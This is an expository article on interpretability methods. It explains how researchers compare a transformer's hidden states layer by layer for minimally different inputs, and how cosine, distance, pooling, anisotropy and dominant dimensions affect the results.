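# Where Transformer Language Models Separate Minimally Different Inputs, Layer by Layer

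## Layers, hidden states and minimal pairs

A language model predicts how a text continues through a series of steps called layers. Between layers, the text is represented as vectors, long lists of numbers that anyone with access to the model's weights can record. Researchers can therefore give the model two inputs that differ in one small respect, record the vectors after every layer, and measure how similar the two runs are at each depth. This experiment is part of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The experiment has no settled name or standard protocol, and researchers have run versions of it on grammar, ambiguous words, school arithmetic and translated prompts.

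The example throughout will be the pair "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is". A competent model continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Warsaw". The inputs differ at the country's name, but the model makes its prediction one word later, at "is", which is the same in both. Somewhere in the layers, information about the country therefore has to move from the position of its name to the position of "is".

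### From token to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early and much-studied model, cuts each half of the running pair into five tokens: "The", "capital", "of", then "France" or "Poland", then "is". The country is at position 4 and the word "is" is at position 5. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector learned in training, which is the starting point for the token's position. In some models, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, the starting point also includes a second vector that encodes the position itself.

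Each layer then updates the vector at every position, using an attention block and a feed-forward block. Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, with h(i, 0) for the starting vector. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one layer amounts to two additions:

m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attention[h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1)]

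h(i, l) = m(i, l) + FeedForward[m(i, l)]

The attention block is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to position i and to every position before it, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and takes the weighted average of the results. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Modern models also normalise (rescale) each vector before a block uses it, but they do this position by position, so it doesn't affect the argument below.

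The vector h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so h(i, l) is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers through l. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

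*VISIT* (2023) describes how models like GPT-2 turn a hidden state into a prediction after the last layer. The model normalises the hidden state at the final token one last time, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers, only embedding and unembedding. It would give the same prediction for both prompts in the running pair, since both end in "is" and nothing moves the country's name to that position. It could only predict which word tends to follow "is".

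### Two kinds of edit

Linguists call two expressions a minimal pair when they differ in exactly one element. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and mean different things, which shows that English treats the two vowels as distinct sounds. Syntax has its own version. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built *BLiMP*, a test set of 67 grammatical contrasts with 1,000 sentence pairs each, around examples such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". They ask whether a model assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. A sentence's length and its choice of words also affect its probability, so they hold these nearly constant: the sentences in a pair have equal length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. (They count "drop by" as one item, so equal length in their sense does not guarantee an equal number of tokens.)

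Minimal pairs can also be used to study hidden states. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 150,000 pairs in English, Chinese and Russian through 104 models and subtracted one sentence's hidden state from the other's. They argue that this should cancel everything the two sentences share and leave only the model's representation of the grammatical contrast. But attention and feed-forward blocks combine the edited word with its surroundings, so the difference also contains the edit's effects on everything computed from it. Their own results suggest this, because the similarity between two difference vectors depends weakly on how similar the sentences are in meaning.

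For a model that answers questions, the most important property of an edit is whether it changes the correct answer. Replacing "France" with "Poland" in "The capital of France is" changes the answer, while replacing "The" with "the" does not, although both edits swap one token for another. Test sets have used both kinds of edit. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to existing test items that usually changed the correct label. For example, a caption saying that two chow dogs are face to face is true of one image, and replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" makes it false. The paper describes adversarial examples as almost the opposite method, because those edits keep the correct label and aim to change the model's decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which borrows ideas from software testing, has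 an invariance test for edits that should not change the prediction and a directional expectation test for edits that should change it in a stated way.

A good model should separate pairs whose answers differ and largely ignore edits that don't change the answer. It can't always ignore these edits completely, because a model that solves a word problem about Anna may have to write "Anna" in its solution. But the name should not affect the arithmetic.

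Models can fail on a problem they had solved when only its wording changes. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and either swapped the characters' names or reworded the numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". Three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs. Rewording numbers did more harm than swapping names in all three models; for Mistral-7B, the rates were 63.1% for rewording and 27.3% for swapping. These figures overstate the net loss of accuracy because they don't subtract problems that went from wrong to right, but they are still far too high for edits that leave the mathematics unchanged.

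### Where a difference can appear

The models discussed here generate text from left to right, and a causal mask restricts attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. This restriction determines in advance much of what a layer-by-layer comparison can find.

The word "of", at position 3 in the running pair, has the same starting vector in both runs. In the first layer, attention at that position draws on "The", "capital" and "of", whose vectors are all the same in both runs, so the attention block adds the same vector. The feed-forward block then has the same input and gives the same output. The same reasoning covers positions 1 and 2, so the hidden states at all three positions are still identical after the first layer. This argument repeats for every later layer, which means the hidden states before the edit are identical however deep the model is. If a researcher measures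 a difference there that is larger than rounding error, the code has a bug.

"France" and "Poland" have different embeddings, so the two runs differ from the start at position 4, the edited position. This difference may be small, since both words name European countries and related words tend to have similar embeddings, but no layer introduces it.

Position 5 is the interesting one. It is the read-out position, the place whose hidden state yields the prediction, and the token there is "is" in both runs. The starting vectors are identical. The feed-forward block cannot create a difference out of identical inputs, so the first difference must come through attention to position 4. Suppose that a head in the first layer gives position 4 the weight a in both runs. The vectors that this head adds at "is" then differ by

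a × [embedding of "France" − embedding of "Poland"] × W

where W is the head's learned matrix. If a is 0.01, a hundredth of the transformed difference gets through. (In practice the weights themselves will shift slightly as well, since "is" need not attend to both countries equally.) Later layers can add more, from an edited position whose own hidden state has changed in the meantime.

Softmax also produces the attention weights, and it never returns exactly zero, so the hidden states at "is" will almost always differ after the first layer. A test for exact equality would return "layer 1" for nearly every model and every pair, which is uninformative. The comparison has to measure the size of the difference, which requires a similarity score and a threshold.

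The prediction is a fixed function of the last layer's hidden state at "is", so if the two runs had identical vectors there, they would give identical predictions. If the model answers "Paris" in one run and "Warsaw" in the other, these vectors must differ by at least enough to change the top-scoring token.

The last position is special in all such work because, under causal attention, it is the only position with access to the whole input (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). An edit at position 4 of a long prompt can affect hidden states from position 4 onwards, while an edit to the last word can affect them only at the end.

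An edit that changes the number of tokens shifts the position of every later token. If inserting "not" moves "is" from position 5 to position 6, a model that adds position vectors to its embeddings starts with a slightly different vector for "is". In models that apply position inside the attention calculation, such as the Llama family, the later tokens still start out identical. None of the argument holds for models such as BERT, in which every position attends to the whole sentence, so an edit can affect earlier words as well as later ones.

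The mask is easy to overlook when choosing examples. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares hidden states at an ambiguous word in two contexts. For the experiment that swaps hidden states between runs at that word, the printed example is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Here the clue to the meaning comes after "bank", so both runs have the same hidden state at "bank" in every layer, and swapping them has no effect. Another pair sets "The bank of the river was muddy" against a sentence that begins "I need to go to the bank". The hidden states at "bank" do differ in this pair, but not because of "river", which comes after "bank". Pairs such as "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear" avoid this problem by putting the clue first. The strength of the evidence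 from the ambiguous word depends on how many of the pairs do this.

### What the comparison asks

The layer at which two inputs separate thus depends on the position. Their hidden states never differ before the edit and differ from the start at the edited position. At later positions, the answer depends on the model. The separation layer is therefore defined for a given model, minimal pair and position after the edit where both inputs have the same token. It is the first layer at which the difference between the two hidden states exceeds a stated threshold. Plotting the similarity between these states against layer gives a similarity curve.

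Knowing where a model separates two inputs can help explain its errors. When a model gives the same reply to two questions that deserve different ones, the difference may never have reached the read-out position, or it may have arrived but had too little effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of the second kind. It compared prompts with and without a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six open-weight models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet the negation moved the logits in the right direction on at least 95% of the pairs. The models had registered the "not", but late attention blocks then pushed the familiar answer back up. Switching off attention from a chosen layer onwards raised Llama-3.1's score on negated prompts from 50.5%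 to 67.8%, the best result among the layers tried.

Other researchers want to locate a computation. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, a prompt that asks for the capital of Poland after a worked example with France and Paris. At the read-out position, the hidden state decoded to "Poland" at layer 18 and to "Warsaw" after layer 19. So the country had reached that position by layer 18 at the latest, and a feed-forward block then turned it into its capital. This was one prompt, with no minimally different prompt to compare it with, but in most of the models they examined, the subject of the question also appeared before the answer. *LinguaMap* (2026) compares the hidden states of prompts in English and in another language, layer by layer, to determine where they begin to diverge.

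Hidden states from late layers also have a practical use as embeddings, the term engineers use for any vector that represents a text. Search engines and clustering tools treat two texts as similar in meaning when their embeddings point in similar directions. Scott and colleagues cite earlier work that gives reason to doubt this method. In that work, models' ratings of the similarity of ambiguous words agreed moderately with human judgement but correlated only weakly with the similarity of the models' own internal vectors. If a model can act on a distinction that its hidden states barely reflect, a search tool built on those hidden states will miss it.

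A similarity curve measures how far apart two vectors are, but not what the difference means or how it affects the output, so researchers often combine it with two other methods. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into the other and measures how the output changes.

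## How the layer-by-layer comparison is run

A similarity curve needs two runs of a model and a little arithmetic. Most of the care goes into making sure that the two hidden states in each comparison correspond to each other. In outline, the procedure is:

```
for each pair of inputs (A, B):
    split A and B into tokens; check that they differ only as intended
    choose a position i in A and the matching position j in B
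    run the model on A and on B; store the hidden states of layers 0 to L
    check that the states before the edit are identical
    for each layer l from 0 to L:
        score[pair, l] = similarity(state of A at i, state of B at j)

for each layer l from 0 to L:
    report the mean and the spread of score[all pairs, l]
```

Two inputs that differ by one word can differ by more than one token. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, gives the example of the drug name "warfarin", which the tokeniser splits into "war", "far" and "in". If warfarin replaces a drug with a one-token name, every later token moves two places, so it helps to print the tokens of both inputs before running the comparison. It also helps to end the inputs the same way. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, compared unrelated Wikipedia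 passages and used only those ending in a full stop, so that the last token was always the same.

A model's state can be recorded at several points in each layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a model chooses between sooner and later rewards, lists five: the residual stream before the attention block, the attention block's output, the residual stream between the two blocks, the feed-forward block's output, and the residual stream after the feed-forward block. A similarity curve normally uses the last of these, h(i, l) in the notation above. In a given layer, the block outputs at "is" may differ greatly between two runs while the residual streams stay close, so a curve of block outputs is not comparable with a curve of the residual stream.

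Papers can differ in how they count layers. Marín lists Mistral 7B with 32 layers, while Zhou and colleagues, in their study of grammatical minimal pairs, list it with 33, evidently because they count the embedding. In the widely used Transformers software library, the last state stored for Llama-type models has already passed through the final normalisation, so a jump at the end of a curve can come from that normalisation rather than from a layer.

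Rounding matters too, because early differences at the read-out position can be tiny. Marín ran the models in 16-bit precision but converted the hidden states to 32-bit before computing any angle or length. Zhou and colleagues stored their data in 8 bits, but they subtracted the two hidden states first. Rounding before subtracting could have erased small differences.

The last step is to average over pairs. The average needs a measure of spread because a mean cosine of 0.9 can come from a hundred pairs that all score 0.9, or from ninety that score 1 and ten that score 0. *LinguaMap* shows how much the pairs vary by giving the standard deviation at each layer. Marín's plots instead show the standard error, which measures how precisely the mean is known. With 300 pairs, the standard error is about 17 times smaller than the standard deviation, so a narrow band in those plots doesn't mean that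 the pairs have similar scores.

### Cosine, distance and relative distance

Write x and y for the two hidden states and ‖x‖ for the length, or norm, of x. Researchers can compare the states in three simple ways:

cosine similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Euclidean distance = ‖x − y‖

relative distance = ‖x − y‖ / ‖x‖

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between the vectors, and it doesn't account for their scale. A distance of 10 is large between vectors of length 20 but negligible between vectors of length 1,000. Relative distance corrects for scale, but it doesn't show whether the states differ in direction or in length.

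An identity that Haim and McNamee use connects the three measures:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos(x, y)

If x and y have the same length, their relative distance is √(2 − 2 cos(x, y)). A cosine of 0.99 then gives a relative distance of 0.14, so two states with a cosine close to 1 can still differ by a vector about one seventh as long as either state.

Scale matters because hidden states can grow considerably from layer to layer. In an experiment from *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026), Qwen-2.5-3B worked on 100 school mathematics problems while the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state at layer 26 with a random vector. The Euclidean distance from the normal run rose from 121.8 at layer 26 to 466.7 at layer 35, which looks like rapid divergence. But the length of the normal hidden state rose from 86.2 to 309.2 over the same layers. Dividing one by the other gives relative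 distances of 1.41 and 1.51, and the cosine was 0.001 at both layers. Nearly all the apparent divergence was growth in scale. (The averages leave out four runs that diverged far more than the rest.)

*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced single tokens in 500 sentences and found that the mean Euclidean distance between the original and altered runs increased with depth, except at the last layer. Without the norms, we can't tell whether the vectors from the two runs were moving apart or only getting longer.

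Cosine similarity avoids this problem, but it's only a good choice if length is unimportant. Haim and McNamee tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by checking whether nearby hidden states lead to similar predictions. For states at different tokens, cosine similarity tracked how similar the predictions were in late layers, while Euclidean distance had no stable relationship with it. For states at the same token (a full stop), both measures tracked prediction similarity more closely with depth. Both states in the running pair are at the token "is", so on this evidence either measure should be informative there.

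They also changed the states directly, on questions such as which month comes five months after March. In late layers, turning the last token's state towards the average direction for another month, while keeping its length, shifted the prediction. Changing only the length did not shift the prediction at any layer. This makes sense at the end of the network, where the unembedding matrix turns the state into logits. Doubling the state there doubles every logit, which makes the model more confident but leaves the same token most likely. In models that rescale the state just before this step, doubling it barely changes the confidence either.

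None of the three measures shows whether later layers can use the difference. If the "France" states at some layer all lay just to one side of a plane and the "Poland" states just to the other, a linear classifier could tell them apart perfectly, even if each pair had a cosine of 0.999. Scott and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own cosine curves, which cannot show the first layer at which a classifier could identify the meaning of an ambiguous word.

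### Rotation or stretching: right and wrong answers

Marín measures angle and length separately, using 300 queries about transport rules, medical protocols and financial regulation, each with a right and a wrong continuation. One query describes an ambulance responding to an emergency in the US and ends with "Dial:". The right continuation is "911" and the wrong one is "999", the British number. Marín ran each query alone, then with the right continuation, then with the wrong one, and recorded the hidden state at the last token each time. Subtracting the query-only state from each of the other two gives two displacement vectors, which give the distance and direction each continuation moved the state.

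In LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, the cosine between the displacement vectors fell to 0.62–0.69 at intermediate layers, while their lengths stayed within 3% of each other. In StableLM-2 1.6B, the cosine fell only to 0.77, halfway through the network. Marín concludes that models separate right from wrong answers by rotating the hidden state rather than stretching it, and that methods that compare only lengths will miss the difference.

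The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it is a mean over 300 queries. If the right answer's vector were 20% longer in half of the queries and 20% shorter in the other half, the mean ratio would still be 1. Subtracting the same query-only state from both answer states also makes the resulting vectors look more alike. If the three original states had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the two answer states would have a cosine of 0, but their displacement vectors would have a cosine of 0.5. The raw hidden states did separate further, to a cosine of 0.49 in LLaMA-2 and 0.51 in Mistral.

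Marín included 52 neutral queries, in which neither continuation is factually wrong. In LLaMA-2, the raw cosine also fell on these, to 0.59, so most of the drop seems to come from processing two different continuations. On queries that require a specialised fact, the cosine fell further, to 0.49, and factual knowledge might explain this additional drop.

The cosines at layer 0 are surprisingly high. If the two inputs end in different tokens, their last-token states at layer 0 are just those tokens' embeddings and should already differ. Yet the raw cosine in LLaMA-2 starts at 0.99, and the displacement vectors in all three models start with a cosine of 1.00. Many of the answers may not have been single tokens, even though the design requires it. LLaMA-2 splits numbers into digits, so "911" is three tokens, and "100" and "500" would end in the same one. If so, the recorded position comes after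 the edit for many queries, and the curve shows the difference reaching that position through attention. Printing the final tokens would settle the question.

### Last token, edited token or average

In the running pair, the curve at the edited position, the country's name, starts below 1 and may then rise or fall. At the read-out position, "is", the curve starts at exactly 1 and falls as information about the country arrives, as it does at any shared token after the edit. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses such a token, the word "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where the adjective determines whether the word means the meat or the animal. It computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) at "lamb" in every layer, then tests how well the distances explain people's judgements of how related the two uses are.

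The token position where hidden states are recorded can change the size of the difference tenfold. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first recorded them at the very end of a chat prompt, on a line break that follows the marker for the model's turn. When they switched to the last token of the option's text, the length of the average difference vector between long-term and short-term options grew from 2.62 to 30.30, and a linear classifier's accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%. They describe the earlier vector as essentially noise, but a classifier can't reach 93% on noise in a two-way choice. The line break is also the read-out position, where the model generates the first token of its reply, so a similarity curve about the reply would have to use it despite the weaker signal.

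Mean pooling averages the hidden states over all positions, so there is no need to choose one. This is convenient when an edit changes the number of tokens, as typing errors often do. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) pools the states of clean and corrupted inputs and computes 1 minus their cosine similarity at each layer. The corruptions include typos, extra spaces, changed capitals and words replaced by homophones. The paper summarises the curve as the fraction of the initial difference that has disappeared by the last layer. This works for pooled states because they already differ at layer 0, but at "is" the initial difference is zero, so the calculation would divide by zero.

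The drawback of pooling is dilution. Take an input of 20 tokens whose hidden states are 20 unit vectors, all at right angles to one another, and replace one of them with a new unit vector at right angles to all the others. At that token the cosine is 0, so its state has changed completely. But the two sums still share 19 of their 20 vectors. The dot product of the sums is 19 and each sum has length √20, so the pooled cosine is

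19 / (√20 × √20) = 0.95

Dividing both sums by 20 to get averages doesn't change the angle. With 200 tokens instead of 20, the pooled cosine would be 0.995. Dilution is worse with real hidden states because they tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. If every pair of different vectors in the 20-token example had a cosine of 0.5, the pooled cosine would be 0.998. The causal mask also worsens dilution because it keeps the hidden states before the edit identical in both runs, and these still count towards the average.

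Dilution weakens as attention spreads the edit's effects to later tokens. A fall in the pooled curve may therefore mean that the difference at each token has grown or that it has reached more tokens, and the pooled score alone doesn't show which.

*LinguaMap* compares English prompts with their translations by pooling each prompt's token representations into an average, and acknowledges that this hides divergence at individual tokens. It argues that a sentence in Arabic or Japanese splits into tokens so differently from its English original that a token-by-token comparison would need a complicated alignment and would add noise. The average is a reasonable summary for the paper's question, which is whether whole prompts are represented alike.

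This argument is convincing for translations. Nearly every token changes, so there is no large block of identical states to keep the average high, and pooled scores can fall a long way. In Bloom-7.1B, the similarity between English and Arabic prompts dropped from 0.97–0.99 in the middle layers to as low as 0.36 near the end. The argument doesn't apply to a one-word edit, where almost every token has an obvious counterpart. For the running pair, a pooled score would include the exact but irrelevant agreement at "The capital of" and hide what happens at "is".

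### Edits that change the number of tokens

The cleanest way to handle pairs of unequal length is to discard them. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models use the parts of drug names, replaces real names with invented variants. Its patching experiments use only cases where the name and the full prompt each keep the same number of tokens across all four versions. They also require the model's probability to differ by more than 0.1 between the fully real and fully invented versions. Only 168 sets remained after this filtering. The second filter would be risky for a similarity study because it removes pairs the model hardly distinguishes, and these may be the ones whose hidden states stay close.

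A researcher can often align inputs of different lengths by counting tokens. If one input contains an extra word, the tokens before it match when counted from the start, and the tokens after it match when counted from the end. In some models, however, the shift in position still changes the starting vectors of the later tokens. Replacing a word is often simpler than inserting one. Comparing "is not" with "is also" instead of "is" keeps every later token in place, but it tests a slightly different contrast.

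When a word splits into several tokens, one input may have three hidden states where the other has one. *Start Making Sense(s)* averages the hidden states of the pieces. Another option is to use the last piece, the only one whose hidden state can depend on the whole word. In the patching results for the medical model Meditron3 in *What's in a Name?*, the peak effect was 0.18 at the last token of the question's subject, 0.09 at the token before it and 0.004 at the first. These results support using the last piece, since averaging would have mixed the most informative state with one that had almost no effect.

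Longer prompts may differ in length in several places at once. The prompts of Rios-Sialer and colleagues state rewards and deadlines, which take different numbers of tokens, but they all follow a template with headings such as "TASK" and "CONSTRAINT". The researchers treat the headings, along with the option labels, rewards and times, as anchors that must match, and spread the tokens between two anchors proportionally. If two neighbouring anchors stand at positions a and b in one prompt and at a′ and b′ in the other, then position p maps to

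p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) × (b′ − a′)

If the anchors are at 40 and 50 in the first prompt and at 40 and 55 in the second, position 44 maps to 40 + 4/10 × 15 = 46. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use this mapping for activation patching, to copy states into the corresponding part of the other prompt. It's less suitable for a similarity curve, because positions 44 and 46 may hold different words, and a low cosine similarity may only reflect that difference. A curve should use the anchors themselves or other tokens that both prompts share.

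### Comparing sets of inputs

Some well-known similarity scores apply to whole sets of inputs, so they don't measure how far apart two particular inputs are. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA takes two representations of the same set of inputs, for instance from two different models. For each representation, it builds a table of how similar every input is to every other, then scores how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. CKA is useful for comparing models whose vectors have different numbers of entries, because a cosine can't be computed between such vectors.

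But CKA can miss the separation that a minimal pair is meant to reveal. Its score stays the same if one set of vectors is rotated or uniformly rescaled, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes for the linear version. It also subtracts each set's average first. Suppose that adding "not" to 1,000 sentences moves every hidden state by the same large vector. Every pair has separated, but the relations among the 1,000 sentences haven't changed, so CKA is exactly 1. CKA gives no score for a single pair, because each set contains only one vector, and subtracting the average leaves zero. The standard estimate is also too high with few inputs, so researchers need the unbiased version if a score near zero is to mean chance agreement.

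Zhou and colleagues have another way of using many pairs, which keeps the information about each edit. Starting from the difference vector of each grammatical pair, they compute the cosine between the vectors of two pairs:

similarity of pairs 1 and 2 = cos(x₁ − y₁, x₂ − y₂)

A high cosine means that two edits moved the hidden state in the same direction, as when a wrong verb ending has a similar effect in two unrelated sentences. The English data alone has 67,000 pairs, which gives a table of about 4.5 billion cosines for each model. The comparison covers all 104 models, using hidden states from five evenly spaced layers of each.

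Edits that break the same narrow grammatical rule had much more similar difference vectors than edits that break different rules. This gap in similarity roughly halved with each step to a broader category of grammar. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether different models gave similar results. They took the closest 1% of a sample as each sentence pair's neighbours and counted how many neighbours two models had in common. The average overlap was 47% for English, 41% for Chinese and 14% for Russian. They attribute the differences between languages to how much text in each language the models were trained on.

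This method can show that a model represents a contrast consistently, but it can't locate a separation layer. The cosine ignores the length of the difference vectors, so two edits can score close to 1 at a layer where each has barely moved the hidden state. To show both consistency and where the inputs separate, a researcher has to report the length of the difference at each layer as well as its direction.

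The result also depends on which token position is compared. Zhou and colleagues use the third token from the end because, they say, the final tokens mark the end of the sentence. One of their pairs is "Beth thinks that Ronald hates her" and "Beth thinks that Ronald hates herself", each followed by a full stop. If the tokeniser adds an end marker, the third token from the end is the edited word. Otherwise, it is "hates", which comes before the edit, so the difference vector is exactly zero at every layer.

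## Why raw similarity scores mislead and how they are corrected

Two hidden states can have a cosine near 1 simply because nearly all of a model's hidden states do. Suppose every state at some layer is the sum of one shared vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, and that the individual parts are at right angles to the shared vector and to one another. The dot product of two states is then 10² = 100, since only the shared parts overlap, and each state has length √(100 + 1). Their cosine is

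100 / 101 ≈ 0.99

If we subtract the shared vector from both states, only the individual parts remain, and their cosine is 0. The score of 0.99 came entirely from a component that every input has, so "The capital of France is" would have scored the same against an unrelated text, such as a recipe. The Euclidean distance is √2 before and after the subtraction, because anything the two states share cancels in their difference.

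### Anisotropy and the random-pair baseline

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured it as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in different contexts. This average would be 0 if the states pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

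This average is a baseline for interpreting other scores. Suppose two uses of the word "dog" have a cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the context has barely changed the word's state, but if they average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than two random words are on average.

The baseline is closely related to the shared vector in the example. For two states drawn independently, the expected cosine equals the squared length of the average state after every state has been scaled to length 1. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports the random-pair cosine and a similar measure, the length of the mean state divided by the mean length of the states. In the example this ratio is 10/√101, or 0.995, and its square is 0.99 again.

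The baseline differs greatly between models. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models and compared the last token's state across prompts. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, drew 5,000 random pairs of states from text in ten languages. The first three rows below come from Schulte and Rügamer, the rest from Holmström and colleagues.

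| Model | States compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | last tokens of different prompts | about 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | last tokens of different prompts | about 0.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | last tokens of different prompts | about 0.8 |
| BLOOM-560M | random states | 0.86 |
| XGLM-4.5B | random states | 0.90 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | random states | 0.95 |
| OPT-6.7B | random states | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | random states | 0.99 |

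A cosine of 0.85 between the "France" and "Poland" runs would therefore indicate strong similarity in Llama but hardly any in Pythia. The two groups of rows aren't directly comparable, because average similarity depends on the sampling as well as the model. Schulte and Rügamer found a roughly flat average across Llama's layers, but they cite another study where the average rose with depth because the study compared tokens within the same prompt. A baseline for a similarity curve should come from the same model, layers and kind of position as the curve.

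### A few dominant dimensions

The shared component need not be spread over the whole vector. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension (each entry of the vectors), so it's possible to see where a high score comes from:

contribution of dimension i = xᵢ yᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each dimension's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random token pairs in four models with 768-dimensional states. Three dimensions accounted for 97% of the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer, and a single dimension accounted for more than 99% in XLNet's second-to-last layer. They call these "rogue dimensions" and conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of the cosine's sensitivity to a few outlier dimensions rather than a property of the whole space.

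A dominant dimension whose value is large but nearly constant raises every cosine by about the same amount and leaves the ranking of pairs intact. If its value also varies a lot between tokens, it determines which pairs look similar. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimensions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. After they removed one dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. For GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one dimension and 23% after removing three. In the earliest layers, removing dimensions made little difference in most of the models.

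Newer models have dominant dimensions too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations, a few entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical, which sit mostly at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. Their size depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but none above 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the hidden state of the token that carries the massive activation keeps nearly the same direction and length in later layers, whatever the input.

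Tokens with very large states particularly distort similarity scores under mean pooling. Suppose two unrelated texts have 20 tokens each. One token in each text has the same state, of length 8,000, and the other 19 have states of length 100, all at right angles to that state and to each other. The pooled cosine is 64,000,000 / 64,190,000, or 0.997, although 19 of the 20 tokens add nothing to the similarity. Leaving the shared token out of the average lowers the score to 0.

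Subtracting one run from the other doesn't always remove a dominant dimension. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used minimal pairs such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store" to extract a negation direction in each of English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese, then computed the cosines between these directions. In Gemma-3-4B the average cosine was 0.960, but one dimension accounted for 86% to 93% of each direction's squared length, and setting it to zero lowered the average to 0.643. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, the same step raised the average from 0.540 to 0.642. The dominant dimension in that model accounted for more than half of the squared length in some languages and almost none in others, so it made the directions less similar. In the Qwen and Llama models, zeroing the largest dimension changed the average by at most 0.002.

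After the correction, all six models scored between 0.64 and 0.68. One entry in each vector had caused the contrast in the raw scores, where Gemma-3-4B seemed to represent negation almost identically in every language and Gemma-3-1B seemed to represent it with only loose similarity across languages.

### Growth with depth

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a hidden state's length tends to increase with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this with a simple model in which every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length after L layers is L, so the state's length is about √L. A later layer that needs to overwrite the state must produce an output of about that length, which makes the state grow even faster. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points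 out that only outputs that systematically oppose the current state would prevent this growth.

Growth in the length of hidden states doesn't by itself change the cosine between them. If their shared and individual parts double together, every angle stays the same. Schulte and Rügamer found that hidden states grew longer with depth in all three of their models, while the average cosine between prompts stayed roughly level.

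Cosine similarity rises if the part that the hidden states share outgrows the rest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the hidden states of each vocabulary item, then took the centre of these averages. The centre's distance from the origin rose about elevenfold over the layers of GPT-2, from 35 to 379, and about seventeenfold in Gemma-2, from 25 to 424. In GPT-2, a typical item's distance from the centre was about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the end.

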